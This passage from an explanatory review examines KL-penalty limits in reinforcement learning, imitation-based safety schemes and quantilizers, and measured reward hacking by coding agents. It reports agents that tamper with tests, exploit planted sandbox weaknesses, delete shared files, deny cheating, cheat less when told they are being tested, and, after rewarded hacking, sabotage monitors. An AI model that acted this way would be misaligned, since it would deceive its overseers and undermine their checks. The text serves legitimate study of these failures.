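They also tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on a small reward model, with a stronger one supplying the gold score. They too found that ordinary reward models appeared light-tailed, so they created heavy tails by raising the size of each reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. With the KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy drifted. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it rose and levelled off. The pattern was similar when they added heavy-tailed noise instead, and when a policy attacked a reward model with meaningless token sequences, which produced extreme scores without the rewards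 being transformed.

The comparison may favour the Rényi penalties. Every run used β = 1, and for the same change in policy, a Rényi penalty of order 2 or more is never smaller than the KL penalty and is usually larger. Raising rewards to the eighth power turns a score of 2 into 256, which makes a KL penalty with β = 1 very weak relative to the reward. A larger β might have prevented some of the collapse. The gold score fell as the policy moved far from its starting point, which looks more like the over-optimisation in Gao and colleagues' curves than the barely detectable change in policy described by Theorem 1.

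## When the trusted policy is itself an imitation

Computing a KL penalty requires the reference policy's probability for each action, and the people a designer trusts cannot supply those probabilities for their own behavior. Designers therefore train a model to predict what those people would do, and they measure drift from that model. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, used a network that imitated human-written summaries. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this substitution weakens the penalty, because a good predictor of careful people still gives some probability to things those people would never do. This argument applies even when the reward lies between 0 and 1, unlike the proof about heavy-tailed errors.

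### Close to the predictor, far from the person

Suppose a demonstrator never takes a certain action, and a predictor trained on the demonstrator gives it a probability of 0.5 percent. The demonstrator's KL divergence from the predictor is 0.005 nats, which would count as an excellent fit. An agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from it, but takes the action once in 200 times, so the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite.

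Better training reduces this gap but does not close it. Predictive models learn by minimising the divergence of the demonstrator from the predictor, which is an average over what the demonstrator does. This penalises a predictor heavily for missing something the demonstrator does, and very little for giving some probability to things the demonstrator avoids. The KL penalty, however, averages over what the agent does, and the agent may concentrate on behaviour the predictor gets wrong.

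### Why a Bayesian predictor can't rule out simple behaviour

A Bayesian predictor keeps a list of hypotheses about the demonstrator, each with a weight. After every action, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the action, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

Suppose a clerk answers customers' emails politely. One hypothesis is that the clerk always does so. Another is that the clerk does so until the first email in Icelandic arrives, and then never writes again. Both hypotheses assign the same probability to every reply before that email, so no number of earlier replies can change how plausible one is relative to the other.

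The Icelandic hypothesis's starting weight depends on the prior. Cohen and colleagues use Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction. Its hypotheses are all the predictors a computer program can implement, and a program of n bits gets a prior weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. The Icelandic hypothesis needs the program for ordinary politeness plus some code to recognise the email and produce silence. If that code takes 10 bits, the Icelandic hypothesis starts with about a thousandth of the ordinary hypothesis's weight. Simpler triggers and simpler new behaviours need less code, so the predictor gives them more probability.

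An agent can exploit this, and most of the KL divergence comes from its first few actions. Suppose the email arrives, the predictor gives permanent silence a weight of 1 in 1,000, and its other hypotheses assign a 1 percent probability to each empty reply. The agent's first empty reply adds 4.5 nats of divergence. But that reply is evidence for the permanent-silence hypothesis, so the second adds only 2.3 nats, the third 0.09 and the fourth 0.001. The total never exceeds ln(1000), or 6.9 nats, however long the silence lasts. If the predictor did not learn from the conversation, ten empty replies would add 46 nats.

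### The theorem

The paper's main theorem replaces silence with the pursuit of reward. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. An event E is a set of possible histories, and it is unprecedented if it has not happened before. Write ξ for the Solomonoff predictor, h for the history so far, and U for a utility function that scores whole histories between 0 and 1. If E happens for the first time now, then for any target v below the best achievable value there is a policy π that achieves more than v and satisfies

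KL(π‖ξ) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))] · ln 2

in nats. (The published statement divides by log 2, which is looser than what the proof gives.) The constant d covers the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions, and does not depend on the event, the time or how far ahead the agent plans. The last term is the complexity of the target multiplied by the probability that ξ gave to the history. The program needs that number to know when its search has found a good enough policy.

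The proof follows the clerk's story except for the ending. For each hypothesis in the predictor, there is a variant that behaves identically until E, then searches for a high-scoring policy and follows it. The variant is at most Δ bits longer than the original, where Δ is the number of bits in the square brackets. Together, the variants therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the predictor's weight when E occurs, so the predictor gives any course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it. The log of the ratio of π's probability to the predictor's is therefore at most Δ·ln 2.

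Some of the assumptions are strong. The predictor is an ideal that no computer can run, and it has unlimited memory of a single life that never restarts. The agent also uses ξ to predict the results of its actions. Like the heavy-tail theorems, this one doesn't establish whether training would find the policy. It also doesn't prove that a high score is harmful. To support that claim, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier arguments that an agent able to seize control of its own reward could hold it at its maximum, and that in some settings this would be the only way to secure a near-maximal reward permanently.

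Collecting more demonstrations helps very little. The bound does not depend directly on the number of demonstrations. More data raises it only when simple events occur in that data and are no longer unprecedented, which leaves a more complex event as the simplest one still to come. The paper proves that the complexity of this simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a round-numbered time step, such as 10^100, is an unprecedented event with a short description. An agent can also wait for a convenient event, because divergence adds up over time and imitating the predictor while waiting adds none.

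How worrying this is depends on Δ, which the paper does not estimate. A budget of 10 nats is about 14 bits, and a tree search with Bayes' rule is far longer than that in any ordinary programming language. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a 10-nat budget for a single answer is unsafe. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the agent would need up to 693 nats. But a long-lived agent that is allowed to drift by 0.001 nats per token accumulates 693 nats in 693,000 tokens, and can use them all at once if nobody limits each step separately.

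Cohen and colleagues also prove that a limit on total variation distance, which measures the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, behaves worse than a KL limit. Under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the flawed utility, even when the reference policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. A 1 percent limit would let an agent do something terrible 1 percent of the time even if the demonstrator never does it, whereas a finite KL limit measured against the demonstrator would forbid it.

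### A teacher who says nothing

To see whether a real predictor has the same weakness, the researchers trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation with a student. The base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model trained to predict text, served as the reference policy and also wrote the student's lines. A small sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

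They first tried the usual per-token penalty but could not find a workable coefficient. Once the agent had found a sufficiently rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning at all. They then built a policy that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. At each token, the network's output set how much of the remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the network's token probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount. The final budget was 20 nats in three runs and 10 nats in four, one of which they discarded because the agent had learned too little.

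With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent, playing the teacher, learned to send empty lines. The student tended to reply with an empty line, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5. Since empty lines use few tokens, the agent could collect many of these scores in one conversation, and it switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agent to change the spacing or reliably silence the student, but it used nearly all of that budget to move towards the same pattern. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model better than the 20-nat agent 89 percent of the time and better than the 10-nat agent 85 percent of the time.

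Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, as in the clerk example. The researchers then doubled the conversation to 512 tokens but kept the total budget the same, which halved the allowance per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. This is good evidence that an agent's behaviour can change completely even when the average divergence per token is low, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total.

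The experiment is weaker evidence for the gap between a predictor and the people it imitates. A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough to make behavior found in only one in 22,000 conversations routine. The researchers think it implausible that a teacher keeps answering remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even that many real conversations, so they infer that the agent drifted further from human writers than from Mixtral. They are probably right, but nobody measured it, and text collected from the web may well contain broken transcripts with empty lines. If such transcripts are common enough, silence is another exploit that the reference policy already contained.

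The set-up also had no unprecedented event, so it did not test whether novelty makes the problem worse. The paper acknowledges that it did not confirm the theory's step that nearly optimal policies are simple because they are optimal. Silence happens to be both simple and rewarding here because of how the classifier treats an empty line.

### An imitator that asks for help

The paper's remedy keeps the KL limit but replaces the predictor with one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), an imitator designed to underestimate the probability of every action. The imitator ranks its hypotheses by weight and retains each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any retained hypothesis gives. When the retained hypotheses disagree, these minimums add up to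 less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

An ordinary Bayesian average gives silence some probability if even one hypothesis predicts that the clerk will fall silent, but the pessimistic rule gives it zero probability if even one retained hypothesis rules it out. Cohen and colleagues call the resulting principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

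If the true description of the demonstrator has prior weight w, the imitator retains it forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it is retained, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and a finite KL budget rules out anything the demonstrator would never do. The agent must be free to decline to act, because the imitator may not give any action enough probability.

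Each request takes some of the demonstrator's time. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that if you cube the probability of a request at each step and add the results over all steps, the expected total is finite. Requests therefore become rarer but need not stop. For example, a request probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy the theorem but still lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps.

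Their toy example suggests that requests for help can be infrequent. A travel agent chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes, and the imitator has about half a million hypotheses about how she chooses. Each run had 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which involved a client. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left. The theorem gives no useful estimate here, because with the example's α of 10^(−14) and equal prior weights, its limit on the sum of cubes is about 10^50.

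Applying the method to a language model would be much harder. The guarantee assumes that the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic. Choosing α also requires an estimate of the unknown w, and nobody knows how to approximate the method well for large models. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the retained hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities.

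### Quantilizers

An older proposal, the quantilizer, limits how much more often an agent may take any action than the people it imitates do. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer ranks the actions in a trusted distribution by the proxy reward and picks at random from the best fraction q, in proportion to each action's probability in that distribution. With q = 1, it imitates the trusted distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the highest-scoring action in the distribution.

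No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was, which leads directly to a bound on harm. If c(a) is the harm of action a, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10 percent therefore does at most 10 times the expected harm of the people it imitates, whatever the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy gives a better guarantee to a designer who knows only the average harm under the trusted distribution.

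Picking from the top 10 percent produces a KL divergence of ln 10, about 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats is a much weaker guarantee. An agent under that limit could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 20 percent, whereas the quantilizer could raise it only to one in 100,000.

The bound's usefulness still depends on how closely the predictor matches the demonstrator. If the demonstrator would never use an exploit but the predictor gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may use it 1 percent of the time. The bound also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes each action separately, because ten choices at q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence 10^10 times as likely as it is under the predictor. Choosing once among whole plans avoids this, but requires a trusted distribution over plans. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in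 repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, examined another assumption. The guarantee holds even if the proxy overrates actions by any amount, provided it underrates them only by a limited amount. Without that limit, large hidden benefits could offset the demonstrators' hidden harms, and a quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and drop the beneficial ones. When hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

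Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with altered rewards. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, which an ordinary agent maximised by falling over. The quantilizers were networks trained on the highest-scoring human demonstrations, and they beat the reward-maximising agents on the true reward in all three tasks. But they clearly beat plain imitation only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The ordinary KL penalty performed similarly in Laidlaw and colleagues' pandemic and insulin simulators.

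### Do trained networks resemble the ideal predictor?

The theorem concerns Solomonoff predictors, which nobody trains. Cohen and colleagues argue that it is still relevant because Solomonoff induction is a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry people whose systems are becoming more careful. They also cite talks by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argues that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite more recent studies of this preference and treat it as possible that networks approximate Solomonoff induction.

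The theorem requires the predictor to prefer simple explanations and also to keep a sensible amount of probability on the hypothesis that people will suddenly behave differently. A network trained on finite data might give that hypothesis much less probability, or much more. If it gave much less, the agent would incur a larger KL penalty for switching behaviour, and so the network would be safer than the theorem suggests. The Mixtral experiment is evidence against this possibility for one very simple behaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether a network reserves probability for something as elaborate as a plan to seize control of a reward.

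Readers on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection in comments on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a post about the paper. One wrote that the plan works only until somebody wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can judge a wider range of results than methods, so they might rightly reward a cure for malaria even if it involved steps no person would have taken. The paper concedes much of this, accepting that any such limit could hold back superhuman performance. It aims for an agent that is "decently-superhuman" and avoids catastrophe.

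Ebtekar and Cohen propose dropping the KL limit and using the predictor's openness to untested hypotheses as an alarm. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows for a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it expects more of the same. When something simple and unprecedented happens, past data can't rule out the hypothesis that this event brings −L from then on, for the same reason that it couldn't rule out the clerk's silence. The expected value falls, and if it reaches −1 or below, the agent hands control to a trusted mentor.

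They prove that the agent will never trigger an event E before a mentor has, if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C) for some constant C. Each extra bit needed to describe a danger therefore doubles the required L, and the theorem's limit on how often the agent defers to a mentor for safety rises in proportion to L. The agent also defers at random times to learn from its mentors, with a probability that falls as t^(−1/3), and in the long run it matches the best of them almost all the time.

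Like pessimistic imitation, the method is only theoretical, because the agent is not computable. The agent also treats good and bad surprises alike, so it cannot reach a simple, beneficial outcome before its mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen add that the agent might build a successor without the same restraint, and that a mentor who then took control of the original agent could be unable to stop the successor.

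## Coding agents that pass the tests without doing the task

Unlike the ideal predictors in those proofs, which nobody can build, coding agents are in daily use, and researchers can count how often they cheat. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits programs until it judges the job finished. Developers often train these agents on rewards from a verifier, usually a test suite. According to NIST, the US standards institute, developers began to encounter reward hacking in training as they came to rely on reinforcement learning for software tasks.

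A verifier checks only what somebody wrote it to check. If a test suite runs a sorting program on three lists, an agent can pass by storing the three sorted lists in the program instead of writing code that sorts. Agents may also alter the tests, find a copy of the answers, or submit a plausible report of work they didn't do.

Most of the agents in the tests described here had finished training, so they received no reward for a high score, and the score only stands in for the proxy reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) calls this kind of cheating specification gaming and mostly reserves "reward hacking" for what a model learns during training. Counting cases of cheating in released agents shows how common the failure is, but finding its cause requires evidence from training.

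### Rates in released agents

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software, though it did not publish the rate. In some cases the model tried to expose a hidden test suite, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

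METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted the cheating. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted the cheats as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust.

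The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Because this result counts models rather than attempts, it is little evidence of how often any of them cheats. The denials are arguably the more useful finding, because a developer can't rely on asking a model whether it cheated.

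The widest gap between models appears in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest figure in the press coverage, 62.8 percent for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

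Gray Swan tests agents on ordinary chores and defines cheating broadly, to include tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In Faisal's example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times, so the difference between 0.8 and 1.1 percent probably comes from a handful of runs, but the difference between 1 and 63 percent is too large for that.

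Coding agents also cheat in real use. The research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that misreported their success or weakened the checks on their work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey of the year's evidence for MIRI, reports that Transluce judged the behavior severe in nearly 2 percent of the sessions.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

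Most reports on these tests give little more than a rate. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives much more detail, although the newest of its 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, are now at least a generation old. The agents worked in a sealed environment with a command line, a Python interpreter and fifteen minutes per task. The tasks were cleaning data and training a small model on it, searching logs for a fault, speeding up a program, and rebuilding records from scattered files. Every task could be solved honestly, and the instructions didn't mention cheating or monitoring.

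Thaman graded correctness and honesty separately, so an agent could be both correct and caught cheating. The grader recomputed the answer on hidden data, while a fixed set of rules searched the log for six kinds of exploit, such as using leaked answers, tampering with the measurement or skipping required steps. A manual check of 50 flagged runs found three false alarms, and a check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. Fabricated or skipped steps were the most common exploit, at 31 percent, followed by leaked answers at 24 percent.

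Each task also had a harder variant with the same opportunities to cheat but more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks. These changes raised the number of tool calls in a typical honest solution from 12 to 23.

| Model | Cheating on standard tasks | Cheating on hard variants |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
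| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard variants. Thaman's explanation is that an exploit becomes attractive when it is simpler than the honest solution. The results for chained tasks fit this explanation, since cheating rose sharply at the fifth link, the first step whose result the agent could not check for itself.

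Each model produced about 275 scored observations, so a model that cheats 1% of the time could still have recorded zero cases. Several observations also came from the same task, which makes them less independent than the paper's statistics assume. But the pattern across models is strong, and it suggests that an agent not cheating on easy tasks is poor evidence of how it will behave on hard ones.

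Models that show their chain of thought gave an explicit rationale for 72 percent of their exploits. They usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time rather than a way around the rules. A monitor that reads the reasoning could have caught many of these cases, but it would have found no explicit rationale in the other 28 percent.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

Claude Opus 4.5 never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks. Rogero reports that its successor, Opus 4.6, tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of software tasks that METR used in February and March 2026. The change of model probably doesn't explain a gap that size, since the two tests also differ in almost every other way.

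Measurements of this cheating differ in whether an agent can succeed honestly. ImpossibleBench, another coding benchmark, uses tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so it measures what agents do when they would otherwise fail. The percentages also measure different things. METR's 80 percent includes unsuccessful attempts to cheat. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool and its own models, had an auditor model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that Claude had retrieved a known fix in 63 percent of the successful ones. The 63 percent figure excludes failed runs.

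Modest changes to a single benchmark can also greatly change how often models cheat. When Thaman repeated the benchmark with protected grading files, stricter checks and less access to stray information, the average rate of cheating fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The rate of correct solutions barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent.

Agents can also become more likely to cheat after seeing a teammate do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models, in which agents could see their teammates' submissions. When the experimenter told agents that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated before anyone had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labelled as rejected.

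Some of the variation comes from how studies detect hacking. Most rely on human readers or language-model judges, and Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants exploits in the tasks so that software can recognise their use. This makes the count more trustworthy for those exploits, though an agent may find others that nobody planted.

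These differences probably explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor found far more cheating in newer models than in older ones, but a smaller increase in OpenAI's GPT models. In the same month, METR recorded its highest cheating rate yet, in a GPT model. *SpecBench*, a benchmark of long coding projects that Rogero also surveys, found less cheating in more capable models. There may be no overall trend, since none fits all of these results.

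An agent can also cheat less when it thinks it is being tested. In a November 2026 finding, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on one task 34 percent of the time, but only 7 percent of the time when told that it was being tested. Asking a model not to cheat can have much less effect. In METR's 2025 tests, a model cheated on a task 80 percent of the time, with or without "Please do not cheat" in the prompt.

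The Fable result makes every cheating rate in this field harder to interpret, because a test that the agent recognises may understate how often it cheats elsewhere. METR raised a related worry in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's overt misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed it, and said that much cleaner behaviour in future models could be more worrying if they had learned to evade detection. The tracker alone doesn't show whether the 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra reflects better training, a test that the model could recognise, or both.

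### Does reinforcement learning cause the cheating?

Developers change the data, size and training of their models all at once, so it is hard to tell what causes differences between unrelated models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero make a fairer comparison because they share an architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on written examples of good answers, and trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. On Thaman's standard tasks, V3 cheated 0.6 percent of the time and R1-Zero 13.9 percent, or roughly 2 cheats against 38. The gap was between 11 and 16 percentage points in each of the four kinds of task.

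Thaman calls this strong evidence of an association but says it does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. R1-Zero never went through the supervised stage that teaches a model how an assistant normally behaves, and this may account for as much of its cheating as reinforcement learning does.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first that its developers had trained further to reason, using reinforcement learning. Three of the eight settings involved coding. In one of these, a programming problem came with a test that required a wrong answer, so only an incorrect program could pass every test. In one of the other settings, a sales assistant could reach its quota by logging an invalid sale.

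The version with more reinforcement learning cheated more in all four pairs, by 32 to 170 percent relative to the earlier version. Averaged across models, the increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others. Developers had trained these models largely on mathematics and coding problems with verifiers, so we would expect a larger increase in coding if the agents had learned to cheat during that training and kept doing so afterward.

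Part of the increase may just reflect greater competence, because some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough into the more complicated settings to cheat. The OLMo pair showed the smallest increase, but its earlier model had already learned from text written by two reasoning models and may have picked up their habits. The later OLMo model also went through direct preference optimisation, so the pair is a less clean test of reinforcement learning. Letting a model reason for longer raised the rate of cheating only weakly, and the error bars overlapped in three of six models, so longer reasoning alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

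In these eight settings, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cheated 56 percent more often than V3. In Thaman's benchmark, R1-Zero cheated about 23 times as often as V3. Both figures can be right, because R1 and R1-Zero are different models and the tests are different. V3 cheated less in both comparisons, but neither ratio alone is a good guide to the size of the gap.

According to Rogero, Alibaba's Qwen team tracked a coding agent's benchmark score during training, with and without a block on cheating, and found some evidence that training reinforced cheating when it worked. When the team blocked certain actions, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands. The CoastRunners boat probably also learned to circle because training reinforced a shortcut that worked.

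Reinforcement learning doesn't inevitably lead to cheating. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 were trained partly with it, and they didn't cheat on Thaman's standard tasks. What an agent learns presumably depends on how often cheating succeeded during training and what other training it received.

### Cheating by habit and acting on beliefs about the grader

A model can hack its reward without any notion of a grader. The CoastRunners boat had none, and a coding agent may have learned to skip difficult tests wherever it meets them. Reward-seeking means that a model acts on a belief about what its grader rewards, and a reward-seeker with a good grader may behave impeccably. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, stress that neither reward hacking nor reward-seeking implies the other.

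In one example, a checkpoint from late in a model's training had to produce a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

Such reasoning is suggestive, but a model can also act on a belief that it never writes down. The researchers therefore changed the beliefs and measured what happened to the behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on invented papers, news articles and textbooks written as though some fact were true. One set of documents implied that the grader rewards a particular coding style while the developer prefers the opposite style. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. Writing f for the style, they defined

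grader gap = (rate of f when the grader wants f and the developer doesn't) − (rate of f when the developer wants f and the grader doesn't)

If the first copy used the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. Without an opposing authority in the documents, a model might adopt the grader's preferred style because it inferred that users wanted it too, or merely because it had read so much about it. The researchers also set the grader against the user and against a fictional European regulation.

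They applied this to several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The grader gap trended upwards during the run. The gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed small and fairly flat, which suggests that later checkpoints weren't just more obedient to everyone or quicker to absorb documents.

The same pattern appeared with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion, while the early checkpoint's changed little.

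The researchers checked the measure by applying it to models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to hack their rewards. For one coding style, the grader gap of gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 points to 86 after this training. The gap changed much less for a second model, whose hacking was weaker after training. Because gpt-oss-120b already had a gap of 33 points before the training, a positive gap alone doesn't show that a model habitually cheats.

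This study is better evidence about cause than the comparisons between finished models, because it follows the same model through training. But it covers only one run, and its checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. It also measures reward-seeking, so it doesn't show how much cheating the run produced. The difference matters to a developer because fixing a verifier removes the reward for a learned habit, but a reward-seeking agent may look for whatever the new verifier misses. Claude Fable 5.2's better behaviour under an announced test would fit reward-seeking, though the announcement may also have made it clearer to the model that the rules mattered.

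### When cheating succeeds in training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, comes closest to an experiment on the effects of rewarded cheating. The researchers first taught a model about some reward hacks by fine-tuning it on synthetic documents, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to use the hacks, and the researchers tracked its behaviour on six evaluations of misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims its developers would reject.

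The researchers dated the onset of reward hacking to when the model cheated successfully in more than 2 percent of the episodes in a training step. Misalignment rose on all six evaluations at about that point. Rogero lists deception, disrupting monitors and sabotaging safety research among the behaviours that became more common, none of which a test suite would have rewarded. The researchers also ran a comparison on the same environments in which they discouraged hacking. That comparison makes the rewarded cheating a likelier source of the change than the coding practice.

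Further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would probably have thought the problem was solved. Telling the model during training that the hacks were permitted worked better, though researchers don't fully understand why.

Because the researchers supplied documents describing the hacks, the experiment shows what can happen once cheating is rewarded, but not how soon an ordinary model would find the same hacks by chance. The documents also affect the KL penalty. A reference policy exposed to a description of an exploit will usually assign that exploit a higher probability, which makes the penalty for adopting it smaller.

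### The missing information about the penalty

Developers seldom disclose whether they used a KL penalty to train a released agent, let alone its coefficient β, the reference policy or how far the trained policy diverged from it. Lambert reports that some recent recipes for tool-using agents have dropped the penalty, but that doesn't show what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google did. Readers therefore can't tell from the published rates of cheating whether the penalty reduces it.

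An agent's cheating rate is not enough to infer the strength of the KL penalty used in training. Suppose a reference policy cheats on 0.6 percent of tasks, as V3 did, and training raises this to R1-Zero's 13.9 percent while changing nothing else. The KL divergence is only about 0.3 nats per task. If a cheat earns one unit of reward more than honest work, the optimal policy for a β of about 0.3 shows this same increase. A high cheating rate can therefore occur with a working penalty, and a low rate can occur without one, since the developer may have repaired the verifiers or later trained the cheating away.

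To isolate the penalty's effect, researchers need two runs that start from the same model, train on the same exploitable tasks and differ only in β. The open replication of MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment includes runs with and without a KL penalty.

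## Cheating coding models trained with and without the penalty

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They mainly wanted to find out whether models that learn to cheat also become misaligned more broadly. They also trained the same models at several values of β, because early runs had suggested that the KL penalty affected the models' reasoning. The study therefore tests the penalty on coding agents fairly directly.

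### Four models and three planted exploits

The researchers used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion. Each model had to solve programming-contest problems in a sandbox with three known weaknesses. It could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so the object would always match the right answer. It could end the program early with the exit code for success. It could also write a configuration file that the testing software loads automatically and that turns failures into passes.

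The system prompt contained a detailed English description of these exploits and an instruction not to use them. The model earned 4 points for passing the tests and 1 for putting its reasoning between the correct tags. The reward did not add or subtract points for cheating itself.

The models in training rarely earned points by solving problems honestly, because the researchers had removed every problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in a single try. The models solved fewer than 2 percent of the rest, so an honest attempt earned less than 0.08 points from the tests on average, while a working exploit earned 4.

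### Cheating at most penalty strengths

In the main runs, β was 0, 0.005 or 0.02, and all four models learned to cheat with most of these values. One run with the larger Olmo model learned to cheat and then stopped. In several long runs, the reward collapsed almost to zero, and then the model learned to cheat again, more robustly. The researchers have no explanation for this.

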